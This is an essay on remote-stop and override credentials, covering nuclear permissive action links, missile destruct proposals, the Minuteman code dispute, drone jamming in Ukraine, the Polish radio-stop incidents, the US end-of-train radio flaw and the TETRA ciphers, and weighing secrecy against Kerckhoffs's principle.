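A range safety officer can destroy a test missile that goes astray, but nobody can recall a nuclear-armed one. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed making it possible to destroy such missiles in flight. He pointed to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each country must make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accident or an unauthorised launch. The United States had built nothing that could do so after launch.

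In Frankel's scheme, satellites and radars would detect the launch, and the officials with authority to launch would decide whether to abort. Satellites would relay the destruct code, a random 32-bit number that matches one stored in the missile. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in geosynchronous orbit would be powerful enough. The missile would accept only a few attempts, and even with 100 guesses an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of hitting the right code.

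Disarming the warhead would be the simplest way to prevent damage, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted the weapon destroyed in a way the other side could verify. One option was to set off the warhead in space at a very low yield, because a country could fake an ordinary explosion.

After an accidental launch, the target country wants the abort to succeed and has no reason to jam it, which removes the main difficulty of aborting a battlefield attack. In a deliberate war, however, an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the missiles after launch. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, quote General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, who objected that a recall mechanism would let agents with inside knowledge turn the weapon into a dud. Retired submarine commanders told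 Frankel they feared extra complexity and unreliability but, if they had to choose, somewhat preferred a destruct system to coded locks that could stop them from launching.

Frankel's answer was a second code, the disable code, which would permanently switch off the missile's destruct system. Controllers could send it once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, and a stolen destruct code would then be useless. Frankel wanted to keep the disable codes high in the chain of command, because a rogue crew that had one could prevent its missile from being destroyed.

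This answers Power's objection only if the president is certain about the launch. If the president launches on warning, before any incoming weapon has landed, the warning may be false, so it must still be possible to abort the missiles. Frankel estimated that the flight would give leaders about 20 more minutes to assess the warning. But if the attack was real, an enemy with stolen codes would have the same 20 minutes to use them. The ability to abort might also make leaders more willing to launch, a risk that Frankel mentions but considers unrealistic.

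John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, a technology executive, revived the idea in 2024 and want an abort mechanism in the missiles that will replace the Minuteman III. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and controllers could contact it for most of that time, until hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals during re-entry. Allen and Levin argue that the fear of sabotage is out of date because encryption and chip security have improved so much.

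They are probably right about an outsider who tries to forge the command. But their argument assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's chips. Power worried about an insider who holds a valid code, and better encryption would not stop that person. The case for the system is strongest for unauthorised launches, because the disable code can protect the authorised ones. Coded locks can prevent many unauthorised launches, and Frankel accepted that fitting them to naval weapons would cost much less.

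### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Both armies in the war in Ukraine jam drones heavily, and only some of the ways around jamming let the operator still call off an attack. Some drones trail an optical fibre, often 10 to 20 km long, that carries the video and the commands. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so unless it snags or breaks, the operator can call off the attack until the last few seconds. Other drones carry software that takes over near the end of the attack. The operator marks a target, and the drone keeps following it after the radio link fails, when nobody can call it back.

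In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones launched from lorries. According to Ukraine's security service, some drones that lost their signal followed a planned route under AI control and struck their assigned targets. Continuing without a link was a reasonable default there, because parked bombers don't move and few civilians are on a military airfield, but it would be much harder to justify in a town.

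Commanders shouldn't count on a recall signal once a drone is close to a defended target. If a drone flying at 30 m/s loses its link 600 metres from a vehicle that its operator has marked, nobody can call it off during the last 20 seconds of its flight. The operator can partly allow for this by checking the surroundings before marking the target, but a person can run 80 metres in those 20 seconds. If the drone then loses sight of the vehicle, it should break off instead of choosing another target, because nobody would have checked the new target and nobody could stop the attack.

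## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. Like the ignition block on the stolen Tahoe, it can only prevent a start. Stopping a missile after launch would take something like the destruct system that Frankel proposed.

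Handling the credentials for remote stops still raises the same problems as handling nuclear codes. Since the 1960s the US armed forces have had to get codes to the right people over links that an enemy might destroy, and keep them from everyone else. They have also had to plan for captured weapons, dead commanders and crews who work around the procedure. A lock that stays shut after a genuine order is like a failed stop, and a lock that opens without one is like a false stop. No other override credential with such high stakes has as long a public record, although the design of the locks remains classified.

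### Weapons in allied custody

In 1960 the United States was placing more nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for NATO allies to use in a war. American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of these weapons until a war began. That December, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites with Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory. At a German airfield they found an aircraft carrying fully operational nuclear weapons, with an allied pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot left without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, but Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

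Agnew had already seen a better answer at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the lock to a coded switch that Sandia's Don Wilkes had invented to prevent accidents. A missile warhead can sense that it has been through a launch, but a demolition charge that soldiers carry into place goes through nothing so distinctive. A coded electrical signal could take the place of the launch. Agnew realised that the same switch could keep an ally from using a weapon until the Americans supplied the code. (Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia but not on the locks, and tells this part from documents and colleagues' recollections.)

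Many officers opposed the locks. Some of the Pentagon's 1961 studies concluded that guards were enough. The armed services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has pieced together the locks' history from public documents, attributes much of the resistance to politics. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) writes that senior generals thought President Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them.

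They also feared, with some justification, that the locks would fail in a war. Stevens records that the batteries and chargers for the first locks became unreliable, and that Sandia sent engineers to Europe to fix the equipment and calm the resentment.

Kennedy signed the order on 6 June 1962, requiring locks on all US nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work. The generals eventually came to support the locks because they could then station short-range weapons close to the front without giving a usable bomb to Soviet troops who overran the position.

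It is less clear how far Kennedy's order was also aimed at American soldiers. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) argued that the locks dealt with physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. But two months later, in the slides for *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) quoted a once-secret passage from the papers behind the order that recommended the locks as protection against "individual psychotics" and against unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. Allied custody explains why Congress pressed for the locks, but at least one of Kennedy's advisers expected them to restrain Americans too.

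Installation was slow. As late as 1974, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock, according to Bellovin's slides, and in 1981 half the locks in use were still mechanical combination locks.

### From three digits to twelve

The first locks were little different from the combination lock on a bicycle. Later ones accepted longer codes and could do more with them.

| Lock | Code | What was new |
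|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Three digits, later four | Two people could each hold half of the four-digit code |
| Category A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews operated with a portable unit |
| Category B | Similar to Category A | Control from an aircraft cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited the number of tries |
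| Category C | Six digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the bomb; this may only have been a late version of Category B |
| Category D | Six digits | Several codes for one lock, including codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

Engineers call it split knowledge when each of two people knows only half of a code. With a four-digit lock it gives weak protection, because a dishonest holder who knows two digits has only 100 possibilities left for the other two. Half of a 12-digit code leaves a million. (There are better ways to divide a secret, in which one share gives no help at all in guessing the whole.)

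A 12-digit code has a trillion possible values, about as many as the 40 checked bits in the flight termination proposal, but the lock also limits the number of tries. If a lock allowed ten tries, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of opening a six-digit lock and one in 100 billion of opening a 12-digit one.

Limiting the number of code attempts is a mistake for a stop command but makes sense for a nuclear weapon. An attacker normally has to reach the weapon first, and the owner would much rather have a disabled weapon than a stolen one that works. However, a saboteur among the guards or a frightened crew in wartime could disable a weapon by entering wrong codes. In the later designs, a weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory.

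Changing the code, which engineers call rekeying, revokes a credential. If an officer with access to a code defects, the others can make that code useless without replacing the lock. They have to reach every weapon that uses it, and until they finish, some weapons will accept only the old code and others only the new one.

If 200 weapons share one 12-digit code, headquarters can release them by transmitting 12 digits without an error, instead of the 2,400 needed for separate codes. However, as with a fleet key, one leaked code unlocks all 200. Since a Category D lock accepts several codes, commanders can group weapons by the releases they expect to order, so that a leak exposes one group instead of the whole stockpile.

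A training code produces a realistic response but leaves the weapon locked, so crews can practise the whole procedure on the real equipment. A robotaxi company could use a similar command to test its staff and its link to its cars every day without halting a car. The command would not reach the actuator, so the company would still have to stop some cars to test that part.

The codes that disable a weapon come closest to a kill switch. Before these codes existed, troops about to lose a position were supposed to blow up their weapons with explosive charges attached to the outside. Stevens watched them practise and was impressed by their efficiency, but was less happy about the damage that destroying a whole store of weapons would do to the surroundings. The Department of Defense now describes a command disablement system that lets a person make a warhead useless without an explosion. A separate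 system automatically damages critical parts if it detects an attempt to reach them, but some US weapons have neither system.

### Unlocking a weapon and authorising its use

Presidents carry a card with a code that proves their identity, but they carry no code that unlocks a nuclear weapon. According to BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), officers in the Pentagon's war room ask for the code on the card before they write and transmit a launch order, which is about as long as a tweet. A briefcase known as the football is also kept near the president. In Eisenhower's time, it held documents that authorised the emergency use of nuclear weapons, including instructions for making them available to certain NATO allies (Arms Control Today, 2025).

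An order to use a locked weapon therefore passes three checks. The war room uses the card to confirm that the president is giving the order. The crew uses an authentication code in the message to confirm that it came from the proper authority. The unlock code then opens the lock. Because the checks are separate, losing one credential does limited harm. President Carter's codes once went to the dry cleaner's with his clothes, and the FBI took President Reagan's by accident after he was shot, but nobody could have armed a bomb with either card.

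Because of this separation, a lock opens for anyone who enters the right code, whether or not the president has given an order. If an officer can get the unlock codes, only the procedures and the other people involved can prevent unauthorized use.

Bombers on alert show why a second lock that opens later can help. When crews kept B-1 bombers ready to leave at short notice, they unlocked the weapons before takeoff, so the permissive action links protected against theft on the ground but gave no protection in the air. A separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented the crew from using the weapons until an authorisation code arrived, which kept the decision with the president after takeoff.

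### Security devices and safety devices

A nuclear weapon also contains switches called strong links, which resemble coded locks but guard against accidents. A strong link isolates the firing system from electricity and closes only when it receives one particular pattern of pulses. Bellovin's slides describe a 24-bit pattern, one of about 17 million possible, and a switch that locks up at the first wrong bit. Engineers choose a pattern that a fire, a crash or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce. The pattern is not secret. It would need to be only if the switch were a security device, which has to withstand people who could look the pattern up.

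For the same reason, a stop message needs an authentication tag even if it already carries an error-checking code. The error-checking code detects errors caused by noise on the radio link, but a forger can calculate it as easily as the genuine sender can.

Sandia kept safety switches and use-control locks separate in the hardware and assigned them to different groups of engineers. A single switch could not do both jobs because, as Stevens explains, the two devices should operate at different times. The safety switch should close as late as practicable, once the attack can no longer be called off, while the lock should open as soon as practicable after a valid order so that the weapon is ready in time.

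The F-4, an old fighter aircraft, lacked the equipment to send the safety signal in flight to a new version of the B61 bomb. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal from the ground when they entered the unlock code, which they would do as late as possible. The Air Force put readiness ahead of safety and chose to bypass the safety switch when it loaded the bombs. Aircraft then stood on alert in peacetime with one of the two safety features disabled. The coded lock was still in place, but it was designed to resist thieves and was no substitute for the switch in a crash.

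### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the central problem the "always/never dilemma". In testimony reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), he explained that the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. If a president lets junior commanders fire on their own judgement, an enemy gains less by destroying Washington, but a confused officer is more likely to start a nuclear war.

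A nuclear weapon must work when ordered and must never detonate without authorisation. Both requirements are stricter than those for remotely stopping a robotaxi. A taxi company can accept a few needless stops a year in return for a stop that nearly always works, and regulators can argue about how many are acceptable. With nuclear weapons, one unauthorised detonation could be a catastrophe, and an enemy that believed the weapons would fail might attack. Feaver therefore treats the balance between the two requirements as one to keep adjusting as threats and technology change, and warns against regarding it as solved.

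Donald Cotter, one of the Sandia engineers behind the first locks, wrote in 1987 that distributing the unlock codes too widely could compromise control, while keeping them in too few places might mean they would not survive an attack. Suppose one headquarters holds the only copy and an attack has an even chance of destroying it. If ten locations held copies, each with the same independent risk, the chance of losing every copy would fall to about one in 1,000, but a spy could steal the codes from any of the ten.

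Encryption can ease Cotter's problem. Bellovin's slides report that air bases keep unlock codes in encrypted form, and suggest that the authorising message could carry the key that decrypts them. Many copies of the codes would survive an attack, and a thief who stole one would still need the key. The message could also stay short, because one key would decrypt a long list of codes. But the same problem would then apply to the key, and someone would still have to survive the attack to send it.

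The US Navy went without locks on its submarine missiles for decades, partly because of the difficulty of sending codes to submerged submarines. Some radio systems are faster than others, but the lowest-frequency one that reaches them carries about one bit a minute. At that rate a 12-digit code would take 40 minutes, longer than a land-based missile needs to fly from the United States to Russia. The other reasons were that no ally had custody of the missiles and that an enemy was unlikely to capture one at sea. By 1997 the Navy had added a system to control the missiles' launch, and the Department of Defense says that crews now need a code from outside the submarine.

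Presidents also prepared for an attack on Washington by giving some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. This practice began in the 1950s, and the authority applied only under certain conditions, such as when an attack had cut off all contact with the president. At various times up to the mid-1970s, as many as seven senior commanders held it, according to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. The authority would be useless if the codes to unlock the weapons were held only in Washington, so these commanders must have everything needed to issue a valid order. The officers who receive an order from one of them then cannot tell whether it is authorised. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance authority favours "always" (the weapons work when ordered) at the expense of "never" (they are not used without authorisation) and of civilian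 control.

Anyone who wants a remote stop to work during an outage faces the same choice. If a local supervisor may stop the fleet when headquarters cannot be reached, the supervisor needs a working credential, and the machines will also accept it when headquarters can be reached. An expiry date or a limited area can reduce the damage from misuse, but cannot remove the need to trust the supervisor.

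The Soviet Union relied more on people, and declined the lock technology when the United States offered it in 1971. According to Bellovin's slides, the Soviet system divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. This avoids the risk of a jammed lock, but it depends on the three distrusting one another enough to refuse an improper order. A former Soviet general has implied that the Soviet Union also had technical controls at some point.

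### The eight zeros

For years, the secret code for America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000, according to Bruce Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a launch control officer in an underground bunker responsible for ten Minutemen (National Park Service). He wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, installed the locks but set them all to zeros so that they could not delay a launch. The checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told Robert McNamara, who believed he had put the locks in place as defense secretary, McNamara demanded to know who had authorised it.

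The Air Force denies the story. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014) reported that the military had told the House Armed Services Committee nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 Minuteman manual, the code switches stand at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has the crew turn a switch to enable the missiles, with no step for entering a code first. A step for inserting an unlock code does not appear in the checklist until the March 1978 manual. According to an official history of the Strategic Air Command for 1977, the command made the change because it needed to take away the control centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. Crews would from then on receive the code in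 the launch order.

The documents show that Blair was right on the more important point. Before the change, a crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles, so the code gave no protection against that crew. It is less certain that the code was eight zeros. The 1973 manual also says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the command. If the equipment stored that code separately from the digits on the dials, the Air Force's denial could be literally true and still misleading. Most of Blair's documents date from the 1970s, so the evidence for the 1960s is his account and the absence of unlock codes from earlier manuals.

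It is also unclear how much credit Blair deserves for the change. He had pressed the Air Force about terrorists seizing a control centre, and published an article on the danger in 1977. Bellovin credits him with getting real codes introduced. The official history instead attributes the change to the command's wish to run the missiles with fewer crews and let one of the two officers in each centre sleep during a shift, which broke the rule that two people must always watch each other. The outside code compensated for the loss of mutual supervision. It was probably the stronger safeguard, since two conspiring officers could defeat the old rule but could not invent a code they had never received.

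Feaver told the senators that when superiors impose tight controls, subordinates have a reason to find workarounds, which the superiors may not know about. The all-zero codes look like an example. The anti-theft immobilisers with guessable default passwords had the same weakness, though nobody intended it. An owner who wants to know whether a remote stop is really secured should therefore have someone outside the operating team try the default codes, because the paperwork will show only that a lock is installed.

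Bellovin accepts that the codes were zeros but distinguishes the device they unlocked from a permissive action link. A permissive action link sits inside the bomb, behind a tamper-resistant barrier, while the device Blair described controlled the missile's launch. Bellovin calls that device a use control system and says it was meant to restrain launch crews, while senior officers had the codes. The Department of Defense's definition of a permissive action link is loose enough to cover both devices, but the same chapter lists missile launch codes separately. Blair's story is therefore not evidence that anyone set the locks inside nuclear bombs to zero.

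Where the code is checked determines whom the check can stop. A launch control does nothing against a thief who removes the warhead and never tries to fire the missile, but a lock inside the warhead stays with it.

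## Deciding what to keep secret

The US government classifies the design of permissive action links, but usually not the signal pattern that closes a strong link in the same weapon. Anyone who builds a remote shutdown also has to decide what to keep secret, which could include the key, the design, the operating procedure, and the existence of the shutdown. The design covers the circuits, the software and the format of the messages. The procedure covers how people use the shutdown, such as how staff check a caller before stopping a car.

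A robotaxi company can issue new keys overnight and a new callback number within days. Changing the design may mean refitting every car. Once the public knows that a shutdown exists, the company can't make that secret again.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the second was that it should not matter if an enemy stole the system, and part of the third was that users could easily change the keys. Cryptographers follow the second as a general rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's security should depend only on the secrecy of its key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated it as "the enemy knows the system".

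The rule exists to make leaks easier to recover from. Suppose a company has 10,000 cars, each with its own key, and one key leaks. The company replaces that key, and the other 9,999 cars are never at risk. If the cars instead obey anyone who knows a secret message format, a leak exposes all 10,000. If that format is built into the hardware, ten mechanics each replacing one receiver an hour would need 25 forty-hour weeks to finish, and until then an attacker could stop any car that still had its old receiver.

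*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out another advantage of keys. Anyone can calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key. An owner who relies on a secret design can't tell how strong the protection is, because nobody can calculate how long an adversary will need to work out the design.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, as Petitcolas notes, designers should treat the method as public while they create it. They don't have to publish the design, so an owner can follow the principle and still keep the drawings private as an extra obstacle. Whether the obstacle is worth having depends on who else would have learned something useful from the drawings.

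### Swire's case for secrecy

Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the two by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The table gives his names for the four combinations of high and low benefit to each side, each with an example from remote shutdowns.

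| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the position of the stop button on a robot | Open source: the cipher that protects a stop message |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the time at which a weapon in flight will give up its search | Information sharing: a flaw that manufacturers have yet to fix |

Secrecy works best for military systems because the defenders are few, can recognise one another and take orders, so their commander can tell them privately whatever they need to know. Disclosure works better when thousands of independent users have to protect themselves and can't all be informed without attackers finding out too.

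Secrecy protects best when each attack is the first of its kind, when a failed attempt teaches the attacker little, and when attackers don't share what they learn. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser on the path, but it is useless once a survivor has told the others where it is.

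A stolen nuclear weapon is close to the ideal case for secrecy, because attempts to unlock one are rare and enormously expensive. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. If a lock inside a weapon worked this way, a thief with one weapon would have one chance in 12 of getting past it. To try again, the thief would have to steal another weapon from an owner who was now on guard. If a €200 car immobiliser used the same trick, an attacker could buy twelve for €2,400 and would find the safe way in after six or seven on average. Once the attacker had posted it online, the trick would no longer protect any car with that immobiliser.

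So the model justifies secrecy for the weapon but not for the car. But it depends on an estimate of how much attackers learn, and Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that this estimate is harder to make than Swire allowed. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard.

The thief may also learn the design without touching a weapon, by bribing an engineer or copying the drawings. If the chance of such a leak were only 3 per cent a year, the design would have a 60 per cent chance of leaking over 30 years of service, and the owner might never find out. The owner could put the safe way in a different place in each weapon so that general drawings would not reveal it, but the position would then be a key with only 12 possible values, far weaker than a proper key.

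Secrecy can still add some protection to a design that is already strong. *Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that secrecy makes attackers work harder and may force them to probe the system, which gives the defender a chance to notice them. It also warns against making secrecy the main defence, because little protection would remain after a leak.

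### The Polish radio-stop signal

Polish trains carry a radio-stop system that automatically brakes any locomotive receiving an emergency signal. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reported that someone sent the signal in north-west Poland on the evening of 25 August 2023 and halted about 20 trains. Recordings of the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin accompanied the signals. Services resumed within hours. By 1 p.m. the following Tuesday, unauthorised signals had stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Radio Kraków. Police had meanwhile arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer.

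The locomotives could not check who had sent the signal. The signal's specification was available online so that equipment from different companies could work together. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said that people had described the command in train forums and videos for years, and that it could be sent with radio equipment costing as little as $30.

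Hiding the specification would probably not have prevented this for long. Train companies, radio manufacturers and repair workshops all need it, and anyone nearby with a receiver can record a genuine signal and play it back. The system has no key, so the signal itself serves as the credential. Like a fleet key, it works across the whole railway, and the railway can revoke it only by changing the radios.

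The amount of harm the signal can do is disputed. Industrial Cyber quoted Andrzej Bartosiewicz, head of a Polish association of security officers, as calling such incidents hooliganism and estimating that several hundred happen each year. A colleague in the association stressed that the signal can only make trains brake, not derail them. Ireneusz Merchel, who ran the rail network operator PKP PLK, told Radio Kraków that staff check unexpected signals by radio and trains move on within minutes.

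In April 2025, Poland's internal security agency announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who it said had been misusing the stop signal for more than a year to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław, risking a major disaster (ABW, 2025). Police caught him in the act, so the signal still worked more than 19 months after the incidents that made it famous.

Replacement has been slow because the signal is built into so much equipment. In 2024 PKP PLK began replacing 500 old radio sets with ones suited to a modified signal that is harder to imitate, according to the Polish Ministry of Infrastructure. The ministry said the railway could switch off the analogue system completely only once GSM-R, a mobile phone network for railways, was running. But Industrial Cyber's second expert warned that trains also brake when they lose the GSM-R connection, so someone who disrupts the network could stop more trains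 than a forged radio-stop signal reaches.

A reader commenting on Hackaday's report argued that Poland should keep its open stop signal and install receivers that locate whoever sends it, because safety systems often have to let anyone trigger them and encryption adds ways for them to fail. This is reasonable for a stop that usually delays trains by a few minutes, and locating the sender would also help rescuers. But authentication need not slow drivers down, since a key stored in each train's radio would let them press the same button as before. Managing those keys across many train companies would be harder, and a driver with an expired key might be unable to warn an oncoming train.

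### The American end-of-train link

US freight trains carry a device on the last car that can apply the brakes when the locomotive sends a radio command. On 10 July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that this radio link has no proper authentication. The advisory, updated that September as CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-1727. The messages carry only a checksum, an error-checking code that anyone can compute, so an attacker within radio range could send a brake command that stops the train suddenly or causes the brakes to fail.

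Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found the flaw in 2012. SecurityWeek reported that he and a predecessor of CISA tried for several years to get the Association of American Railroads (AAR), whose committee maintains the standard, to fix it, but that they reached no consensus. The AAR called the flaw theoretical, according to TechRadar. Smith could not easily prove otherwise, because the federal railway regulator had no test track of its own and the AAR refused access to working sites. In 2024 the AAR's director of information security was still arguing that the devices were near the end of their life and did not need urgent replacement.

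Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AAR chose a new protocol in May 2025, two months before the advisory. The plan was to start replacing about 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear-end devices in 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Smith did not expect the new systems to be ready before 2027, 15 years after he found the flaw. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said no software fix was planned for the existing devices and only new equipment would solve the problem.

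People can reasonably question whether CISA should have published a flaw that nobody could yet fix. CISA's general advice about firewalls and private networks can't stop a forged radio message, so the advisory gave railways little immediate help. CERIAS argues that people who publish flaws to force a fix often harm the public they claim to defend, but Schneier argues in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that keeping vulnerabilities secret does not help security.

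CISA was probably right to publish this flaw, because the people who could fix it had known about it for 13 years. During that time, an attacker could have found it independently, while a railway that hadn't heard of it had no reason to demand better equipment. Several manufacturers built to the same standard, so a railway could not avoid the flaw just by switching brands. Swire argued in a 2001 draft that organisations without competitors tend to hide more than is good for the public. CISA knew of no attack that used the flaw, though a railway might easily mistake one for a brake fault.

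The talks should have had a deadline from the start. A researcher can report a flaw privately and agree to wait, say, a year for a repair plan. If none appears, the researcher can put pressure on the manufacturers by publishing the type of flaw and the affected equipment, while leaving out the message format an attacker would need.

### The secret TETRA ciphers

Neither railway system had a key to protect. TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries, had keys, but its ciphers were also secret. Some power grid and railway operators use it to send commands to remote equipment, so its weaknesses matter for stop commands too. The European standards institute ETSI developed TETRA in the 1990s and gave the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who agreed to keep them confidential.

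Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, bought a TETRA radio, extracted the ciphers and announced their findings in July 2023. One cipher, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key but shortened it to 32 bits inside the radio. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a computer testing 100 million a second would try them all in 43 seconds. With the full 80 bits, the same computer would need about 380 million years. ETSI denied that this was a back door and said export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Either way, buyers who relied on the advertised key length had no way to discover the difference. Later that year, ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

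In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported more weaknesses. Some users add a second layer of encryption to TETRA, but in the product the company examined, this layer reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The researchers also found that TETRA did not authenticate messages properly, so an attacker could insert false ones into the traffic.

As far as the public knew, the secrecy held for more than 20 years. A defender of secrecy could count that as a success, but an intelligence service that broke TEA1 in 2005 would have had every reason not to disclose it. If the algorithm had been published, outside cryptographers would very likely have spotted the 32-bit key within weeks, before operators had spent years installing the radios.

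### Why the nuclear locks remain classified

The first permissive action links relied partly on obscurity. Engineers disguised the switch's appearance and markings so that its purpose would be unclear to anyone without the weapon's manual. They also realised that a thief might wire around the lock instead of guessing the code. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began work on a system that would disable the weapon if anyone tampered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach would work.

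Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that the later locks were believed to withstand a thief who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory, but not the code. If so, the locks satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle even though the government has never published their design. Their designers assumed that an enemy might know how the locks work, and classification makes that harder to learn.

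Swire's model supports that choice. Publication would help the defenders little, because only a few laboratories can change the locks and the government can consult them privately. It could help a thief a great deal if the locks had a flaw that nobody had noticed. Secrecy does mean that outsiders have to take the judgement of 1987 on trust, as buyers once did with TETRA. They have more reason to trust it than TETRA's buyers had, because the government that owns the weapons would suffer if the locks were weak, and it has laboratories able to attack them. The people who knew about TETRA's shortened key did not depend on it themselves.

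The failures in Poland and at ETSI are also a biased sample. A secret design that withstands every attack produces no news, so nobody can count the successes. But the failures show that secrecy can hide a weak design from its own users for decades. Before relying on a secret stop system, a buyer should insist that independent engineers examine the full design and be allowed to publish their verdict, even if they can't publish the details.

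### Procedures, routes and alarms

Some operating procedures have to be public, such as the plans for first responders that California makes robotaxi companies publish. Others are worth hiding because keeping a key secret can't substitute for hiding them. CITP gives the example of a troopship, which has to cross the ocean, so the navy can only hide its route. The time limit on a loitering munition is also worth hiding, because an enemy who knew it was 20 minutes could take shelter for that long. The crew can set a different limit for the next flight, so the secret has to last only until the weapon lands or explodes.

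Secrecy also makes alarms against misuse more effective. Swire compares a pit, which others discover once one trespasser falls in, with a hidden camera, which can record many trespassers without any of them noticing. Suppose a robotaxi company's alarm goes off whenever one login stops more than five cars in an hour. Someone who has stolen a login and knows the threshold will stop five cars, then wait until the hour is up. The company should publish that it monitors stop commands, which may deter dishonest staff, but share the threshold only with the few people who run the alarm.

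Keeping procedures secret from the people who have to carry them out is dangerous. If only the day shift knows how to verify a police request, a genuine stop order at night may fail.

### Hidden shutdowns

A thief who doesn't know that a car has a remote shutdown will steal it anyway, though the shutdown may help to recover it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the same problem with secret military capabilities. A state can't deter anyone with a capability it conceals, and an enemy may not believe a bare claim to have one. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may teach the enemy how to respond. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States lost much of the ability and took years to recover some of it.

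A shutdown with a proper key largely avoids this dilemma. The owner can stop a car in front of television cameras, and thieves will learn that the command works without learning how to send it. They may block the antenna, but most would think of that anyway. Blocking doesn't defeat a lock that needs regular renewals, such as the one Zittrain proposed for tanks, so its owner has even less reason to hide it. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can potentially duplicate it and if the adversary may struggle to counter it. A shutdown that still works after everyone knows about it fits both conditions. Frankel's proposed destruct system for nuclear missiles would have required disclosure, because it could reassure other countries only if they knew about it.

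The argument for secrecy is strongest when the shutdown method depends on a flaw that the other side could repair. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Green and Long think this was an obvious programme to hide, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. A country that exports drones might leave a hidden way to disable them in case the buyer becomes an enemy. But a third country could find it and use it first, and the exporter could not warn the buyer without revealing what it had done.

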